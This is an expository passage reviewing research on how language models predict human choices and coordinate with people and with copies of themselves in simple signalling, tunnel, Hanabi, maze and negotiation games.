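A model can predict people badly and still do well with them if the right action doesn't depend on the prediction. Liu and colleagues measured only how well models predict people. Alekseenko and colleagues and Kim recorded what models would play against opponents described only in the prompt, so the models' expectations have to be inferred from their guesses. Teo's experiments compare groups of models with groups of people but include no mixed groups.

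*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, separately on predicting people's moves and on playing against them. The data came from MobLab, a platform that has recorded tens of thousands of people playing economic games. In one test, a model was given a person's earlier moves in a game and predicted the next one. In another, it played the two-thirds game against recorded human guesses and tried to win.

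Claude Opus 5 predicted best, but its predictions were off by an average of 17.7 points on a 0 to 100 scale. In the two-thirds game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 had the highest win rate, at 17 per cent. This isn't necessarily poor, since an average player in a group of ten would win 10 per cent of games. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, won 10 per cent.

The five models that predicted people's next moves most accurately were also the five that won most often. But a model can reproduce what people do in general without being able to use that to win. Centaur, a language model trained further on records of psychology experiments, came second overall at reproducing the range of people's answers but won only 4 per cent of its games.

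The six general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues examined made people look too much alike. The spread of their predicted answers was between 53 and 70 per cent of the real spread, compared with 93 per cent for Centaur. Part of this narrowing is expected from any careful predictor, because guessing near the middle for everyone gives the smallest errors when it can't tell people apart. But a model used to simulate partners would leave out the unusual ones, as the clones in Overcooked did.

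Huang and colleagues' scores show that newer models still don't predict people's choices reliably. The scores don't show whether the wrong predictions tend to be too rational, so we can't use them to check whether Liu and colleagues' main finding holds for the models of 2026. When Huang and colleagues trained two models further on nearly 650,000 records of behaviour, the match with the overall range of answers improved by 46 to 63 per cent, but predictions about individuals, which a partner needs, improved by only 4 to 12 per cent.

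### What people expect of language models

People also make assumptions about language models, and these can be just as wrong. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play the two-thirds game for a prize of 3 pounds, first against two other students and later against ChatGPT and Claude. The students' average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the language models ($p = .004$). The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2 to 15.3 per cent.

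Six of the eleven students who chose 0 against the models said the models would be able to reason their way to 0. Four others expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone could share the prize. But both models, early versions GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, had chosen 50. GPT-3.5's explanation was that 50 is in the middle of the range.

The drop in the average guess is less certain than it looks, because everyone faced the other students first. Some may have guessed lower against the models because they had thought about the game for longer. This was most likely in the one session, out of four, that began with the game against two other students. Without that session, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer significant ($p = .153$). The evidence for the increase in zeros weakened somewhat less ($p = .066$).

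The students who chose 0 were badly wrong about their opponents but lost nothing as a result. With guesses of 50, 50 and 0, the average is 33.3 and the target is 22.2, so 0 is closer than 50 and wins. Any guess below 50 would have won the whole prize. If the prize had instead required all three players to choose the same number, a student who expected two models to choose 0 when both chose 50 would have won nothing.

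## Language-model agents paired with each other

Hayler and colleagues paired language-model agents in games where the two players' choices have to fit together. They kept the games much simpler than full Hanabi or Overcooked so they could see where coordination broke down.

### Nine games and two kinds of agent

The study used two kinds of agent. On each turn, a text agent reads the rules, its role and the history of the game, then chooses one action. A code agent reads only the rules and writes a program with a complete policy for each role. Both kinds were told in the prompt that they would play with independently built partners, and asked to make choices that would work with them.

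The table shows how often two text agents running on the same model failed badly, which in Cat and Dog means scoring 0 or less.

| Game | What the players have to do | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal an animal with a light, or pay to show it | 53% | 9% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play a similar signalling game for ten rounds | 4% | 16% |
| The same, with permuted signals | Signal with buttons whose effect the sender can't see | 8% | 14% |
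| Tiny Hanabi | Signal one of two cards; one code is best | 23% | 10% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal one of two cards; two codes are equally good | 21% | 20% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that breaks if both stay on it | 14% | 10% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Swap ends of a tunnel with room for one in the middle | 0% | 2% |
| Matrix Game | Pick a row and a column whose shared cell pays | 34% | 22% |
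| Permuted Levers | Pull the same lever, each seeing different numbers on them | 2% | 2% |

Hayler and colleagues wanted rates near zero in games this simple, but found high rates in seven of the nine. They tested text agents from different models mainly in Cat and Dog because such tests were expensive.

### A signal with two natural meanings

In Cat and Dog, removing the wall earns a safe 5 points. Signalling with the light scores more on average only if Bob is more than 75 per cent likely to read the signal as Alice means it. Most pairs of different text agents averaged well below 5 points.

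In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and GPT-5.2 played Bob:

1. Gemini noted that nothing in the rules favoured either code.
2. It then argued that doing something usually goes with the first option, so "on" should mean cat.
3. It considered the safe 5, but expected another AI or a rational player to try for 10.
4. GPT-5.2 saw the light, took it as a warning, and concluded that "on" naturally meant dog. It didn't consider declining to guess.

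Gemini correctly assumed that GPT-5.2 would aim for the best result, but wrongly assumed that it would find the same code natural. Each model treated its own first association as if it were common knowledge.

Programs failed in the same way. The next table gives average scores in Cat and Dog for programs written by five models. Each program contains an Alice and a Bob, so the researchers could pair an Alice with the Bob from the same program or from a different one.

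| Model | Halves of one program | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |

The figures in the middle column are rough because each model wrote only six programs, which gave three pairs. GPT-5.2 and Gemini still stand out because each wrote programs that agreed almost perfectly with one another but lost points, on average, when paired with other models' programs.

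### More reasoning helps some models and hurts others

When Hayler and colleagues let GPT-5 mini reason for longer, its average score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.2 to 0.9. Grok 4.1 Fast also scored lower with more reasoning, though the differences were within the margin of error. The longer these models reasoned, the more often they invented a convention and expected their partner to follow it.

Three newer models went the other way. The table shows how often each one removed the wall as Alice.

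| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |

The gain for GPT-5.6 Sol is small. Even at high effort, it removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2, which removed it about 75 per cent of the time. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, nearly always removed the wall as Alice and declined to guess from a signal as Bob. Being better at mathematics or programming evidently doesn't make a model better at accounting for the lack of an agreement with its partner.

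### Told that the partner is an identical copy

Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with itself because it always used "on" for cat. Hayler and colleagues tested whether other models could do the same when the prompt stated that their partner was an identical instance of the same language model in a different role.

This was true, and it should have helped. If a model consistently treats one code as the natural choice, its copy will too, and the two can collect 10 points instead of 5. Unlike Kim's two-thirds game, where a model could give the textbook answer of 0 without self-knowledge, Cat and Dog has no textbook code, so a model can succeed only by having a consistent habit and relying on it.

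Coordination got worse. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5 per cent of cases, down from about 75 per cent, and otherwise turned on the light, whichever animal it saw. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think had removed the wall more than 95 per cent of the time, but now did so only about half the time when they saw a dog. When playing Bob, they also guessed more often instead of declining.

A light that is always on tells Bob nothing. Let $a$ be the probability that Alice turns on the light for a cat minus the probability that she does so for a dog. Let $b$ be the probability that Bob says "cat" when the light is on minus the probability that he says it when the light is off. If Alice never removes the wall and Bob always guesses, he is right with probability $(1 + ab)/2$, so the average payoff is

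$$20 \cdot \frac{1 + ab}{2} - 10 = 10ab.$$

If Alice always turns on the light, $a$ and the average payoff are both 0, however well Bob knows her. The statement made GPT-5.2 give up a guaranteed 5 points to send a signal that carried no information.

The formula also shows how consistent copies have to be. A language model picks its words partly at random, and most of the leading models vary their answers even when users set this randomness to its minimum. Two copies can therefore answer the same question differently. Suppose a model uses "on" for cat with probability $s$ each time, in either role, and the opposite code otherwise. Then $a$ and $b$ both equal $2s - 1$, and the average payoff is

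$$10(2s-1)^2.$$

At $s = 0.7$ this is only 1.6 points. It passes 5 at about $s = 0.854$, so a model that follows its favourite code 85 per cent of the time would still do slightly better by removing the wall. Because the expression is a square, copies of this kind can't average less than 0 in the long run, so Claude's −7.50 with its own programs must be partly due to chance. Different models can average less than 0, because one may favour the code that the other reads backwards.

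GPT-5.2's behaviour was quite regular, so random variation doesn't explain it, but the format of the game may. A text agent that sees a cat only has to decide how to signal a cat, and turning on the light seems the obvious way to signal something. If it sees a dog, the same reasoning leads to the same action. A code agent has to write down what it would do for both animals, and the programs that GPT-5.2 wrote separately agreed almost perfectly. So the model may well have a stable preference between the two codes, which it fails to apply when it sees only one animal at a time. The comparison is loose because the code agents weren't told that their partner was a copy.

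Hayler and colleagues conclude that the models act as though they had a consistent idea of what is natural when they don't. The researchers can't tell whether this happens because a model reasons badly about its partner or because it fails to notice that the two have no shared convention.

### Copies that mirror each other

Perfectly consistent copies have the opposite problem when the task requires them to do different things, as with the dropped phone call. In Narrow Tunnel, two agents start at opposite ends of a row of five squares and have to swap places. Only the middle square is too narrow for both. If both try to enter it on the same turn, or if both wait, neither moves. Each turn lowers the score by a point.

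If each agent independently enters with probability $g$, exactly one of them enters with probability $2g(1-g)$. This is one half if $g$ is 0.5, less than a tenth if $g$ is 0.95, and zero if both always go or always wait. Randomness can therefore get identical agents out of the tunnel, even though it disrupts a shared code in Cat and Dog. A shared rule, such as letting the agent on the left go first, would work too.

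Text agents rarely failed here, perhaps because their answers vary from turn to turn, but programs failed more often. When paired with each other, the two halves of each program by Claude Opus 4.5 crossed for −5 points, the best average of any model, but halves of programs it had written separately averaged −68.3. One pair at −5 and two at −100 would give exactly that average, so the halves in two of the three pairs probably blocked each other until the game ended.

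Hayler and colleagues modelled the tunnel on a video that one of them, Jakob Foerster, posted in July 2024. They describe it as showing two driverless Waymo cars hesitating at a narrow passage, each trying to let the other through. Waiting works well with human drivers, who usually go ahead, but it leads to deadlock when the other car also waits.

The video shows how the cars moved, but viewers have to infer why the software moved them that way. ABC News' *Waymos locked in standoff after self-driving cars struggle to turn at intersection* (2026) later showed two of the cars blocking each other in Miami Beach. But after an apparent standoff in San Francisco, Waymo said two cars had made "minor contact at low speed" while turning in a dead-end street, according to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*. Cars that appear to be in a standoff may therefore have stopped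 for some reason other than yielding to each other.

A five-square tunnel is also much simpler than a real street. Hayler and colleagues call good play in their games necessary but not sufficient for reliable coordination in the real world. It is easy to accept that good play isn't sufficient, since the games leave out nearly everything else a deployed agent has to do. But it may not be necessary, because software agents can often exchange messages, follow an existing protocol, or ask a person. An agent that fails a silent one-round game may therefore never face one at work. The failure rates also depend on the payoffs and prompts the researchers chose, and they don't estimate how often any product fails.

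In a larger game, a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three numbers and a single life, most failures again came from conventions that only one player assumed. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted at two cards to point out a playable red 1, but the other card was a yellow 1 that the team no longer needed. GPT-5.2 assumed that its partner would hint only at useful cards, played the yellow 1 first and lost the game with a score of 0.

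### What names and languages change

Agents trained by reinforcement learning usually see symbols without meaning, but language models read words, and the wording affects their choices even when the payoffs stay the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. When the rules were in German, Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point.

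Many programs based their code on word order, matching the first animal to the first state of the light. "Cat" comes before "dog", but agents disagreed about whether "on" or "off" comes first. Some put "on" first, as in the phrase "on and off", and used it for cat. Others put "off" first, treating "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which is also their alphabetical order, and used "off" for cat.

Translating the rules into German can reverse such a code, depending on which word the translator chooses for "on". *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), the reverse of the English order. If the German rules label the switch *aus* (off) and *ein* (on), alphabetical order pairs "off" with the dog, and a partner who read the English rules will misread every signal. If they use *an* for "on" instead, that word comes before *aus*, so both orders are the reverse of the English ones and the two codes agree.

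The names of actions can also help agents coordinate. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player signals card 1 or 2 by choosing A or C, or plays B for a safe 8 points. Both ways of matching the letters to the cards score 10. Paired programs written by different models averaged 9.53, because nearly all of them matched A with 1 and C with 2. A method that ignores names would have scored only the safe 8. In the original Tiny Hanabi, only the reverse code, A for 2 and C for 1, always scores 10. Some models used that code and others used alphabetical order, so the average fell to 6.48.

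More than one way of ordering the options may seem obvious. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, Alice uses a square or a circle to signal a blue or red lever. Grok 4.1 Fast followed the order in the prompt and used the square for blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted the words alphabetically and arrived at the opposite code, with the circle for blue, which it explained was a Schelling point.

Text agents did best in Hint-Guess, a game in which one player shows a card to hint at a target card. If the player has no card that matches the target, a person may show one that matches nothing, so that the partner rules out the cards that could have been hinted at more directly. Text agents nearly always gave the hints people would give, and scored about as well as people do. Code agents mostly relied on sorting the cards. Models therefore seem to learn some shared conventions from human writing, but they don't learn a reliable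 way to tell these from conventions they invented themselves.

### Shared written principles

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text, called a coordination-friendly definition, and put it in every agent's prompt. Their version tells the agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether a different, equivalent code would have worked as well, and whether the players could have swapped roles. This is close to the idea behind Other-Play, but written as advice instead of built into training.

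The principles worked completely for text agents in Cat and Dog. Hayler and colleagues tested all 16 pairings of four models, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in five games each. Pairs of different models averaged 2.9 points without the principles, but once given them, every pair scored exactly 5 in every game. When the models instead received examples of good coordination from other games, the average rose to 4.8, but some pairs still failed badly.

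One developer could benefit from the text even if the other ignored it, since any sensible Bob can respond to a removed wall. In other games, the text helps only if both players use it. The table gives average scores for programs by different models.

| Game | Halves of one program | Different models | Different models, with principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 96.3 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
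| The same, with permuted signals | 73.4 | 51.2 | 43.7 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 6.48 | 6.55 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.87 | 9.53 | 7.10 |
| Brittle Bridge | −185 | −147 | −93 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.5 | −21.8 | −16.0 |
| Matrix Game | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Permuted Levers | 4.58 | 5.49 | 5.92 |

Outside Cat and Dog, the gains were small or uncertain, and scores fell in three games. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, nearly all the programs had shared a convention, but some stopped using it when given the principles.

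The principles also made text agents too cautious in Ad-Hoc Conventions. Over ten rounds, two agents can learn a code from their early mistakes, and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points out of 100 without the principles. With them, it gave up points to reveal the lever in every round and scored exactly 50. The failure rate doesn't reflect this loss because Hayler and colleagues count a game as a failure only at 49.5 points or less. By that measure, Grok improved from 4 per cent to zero.

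Agents showed another kind of caution in Brittle Bridge, where a collapse loses 1,000 points. Grok's text agents failed in 14 per cent of games without the principles and 30 per cent with them, but their average score rose from −149.7 to −15.9. A single collapse in the 50 games with the principles would have brought the average below −20, so the bridge cannot have collapsed in any of them. Instead, the agents had begun to wait for each other to step onto it.

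An automated search for better principles used GPT-5.4 to repeatedly add, remove or reword a sentence, and kept versions that raised the scores of separately written programs in Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge. It produced a single sentence that favours actions which make sense under several readings of the situation. That sentence helped Grok's text agents more than the handwritten version did. Neither version improved scores in the small Hanabi game.

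### Agents that can talk

Two agents that can exchange messages can ask about each other's conventions instead of guessing, but they have to notice that they should. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 language models and a six-by-six maze. Each agent saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together showed the whole maze. The agents could write anything to each other, but they had to agree on each move.

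Davidson and colleagues also gave a single agent both half-maps, to separate teamwork from skill at mazes. Most models could solve at least part of the maze alone. Nearly all did reliably worse when they worked with an independent copy of themselves, and performance often dropped the most for small models made by compressing larger ones.

Agents with the same training don't always use the same notation. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, the first agent gave positions as row then column without saying so, and the second read them as column then row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the agents had no early sign of the mismatch. The first agent also misread part of its own map.

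The pair's success depended heavily on the opening message. OpenAI's o3 typically began by defining a coordinate system, stating where the start was and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini explained the map's symbols but proposed no system. When the two worked together, they covered 77 per cent of the route on average if o3 wrote first, and 62 per cent if GPT-4.1 mini did. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote first, o3 partly copied its looser style. A single opening message from o3 also substantially improved the results of two weaker agents that then continued without it. Bringing in o3 later, to rescue a conversation that two weak agents had started, helped less.

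False expectations about the partner explain only part of the gap, because a long conversation also gives each agent more chances to misread its map or lose track of its position. Copies of the same model disagreed less often than different models did, so a conversation with few disagreements doesn't prove that both agents understand the maze the same way.

*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) used the same maze task to study what agents should tell each other. An agent that only names its preferred action doesn't show how sure it is. Suppose Alice thinks that "yes" is 70 per cent likely to be right. Bob's further evidence either raises this to 85 per cent or lowers it to 55. He answers "yes" in both cases, so Alice learns nothing. If he says "55 per cent", she can combine it with evidence that only she has, and may find that the true figure is 45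 and the answer should be "no". In the paper's example, exchanging only actions leads to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

The partner must be able to trust the probabilities an agent states. When a calibrated agent says 70 per cent, it is right about 70 per cent of the time. Language models are often overconfident or lean toward what the previous speaker said, and simply asking them for probabilities often worked no better than exchanging actions. Shi and colleagues then used past conversations to learn how stated probabilities related to actual success, and corrected the probabilities accordingly. This consistently improved the agents' decisions. The correction relies on a partner's past results instead of assuming that its stated probabilities are accurate.

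### Training language models with their own copies

Developers can also train language models by self-play, as with the Overcooked and Hanabi agents. An early test suggested that the results carry over to people better than they did in those games. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used GPT-3.5 and a negotiation game where two players divide books, hats and balls. The players value the items differently, and neither sees the other's values. After talking, each submits a proposal, and both get nothing unless the proposals are compatible. In the cooperative version, each player's reward is the combined value of what both players receive.

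The model played 500 games with a copy of itself. The researchers then trained it further on the conversations with above-average scores, and repeated this process for ten rounds. In the cooperative version, the model's average score with a copy rose from 0.7 to 12.1. Its average score with people, whom the researchers paid for each point, rose from 4.6 to a peak of 11.6 and then began to decline.

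Before training, the model did better with people than with itself, because people could guide it past its mistakes. Much of what it learned in training was how to follow the rules, which is useful with any partner. The share of cooperative games in which it made formal errors fell from 56 per cent to less than 1 per cent. It also already knew ordinary English, so it didn't have to invent a code.

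The model's ability to fit in with its partner carried over less well to games with people. After ten rounds, it reached a valid agreement in 91 per cent of games with its copy and 64 per cent with people. The rate with people was lower partly because they made mistakes of their own. The model found a division where neither player could do better without hurting the other in 90 per cent of games with its copy, but only 38 per cent with people.

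Liao and colleagues found the weakest transfer in the strictly competitive version, where self-play has its strongest theoretical guarantee. There the model learned to reach valid agreements with a copy of itself, but it didn't improve against GPT-4, and in early trials it routinely failed to reach agreements with people.
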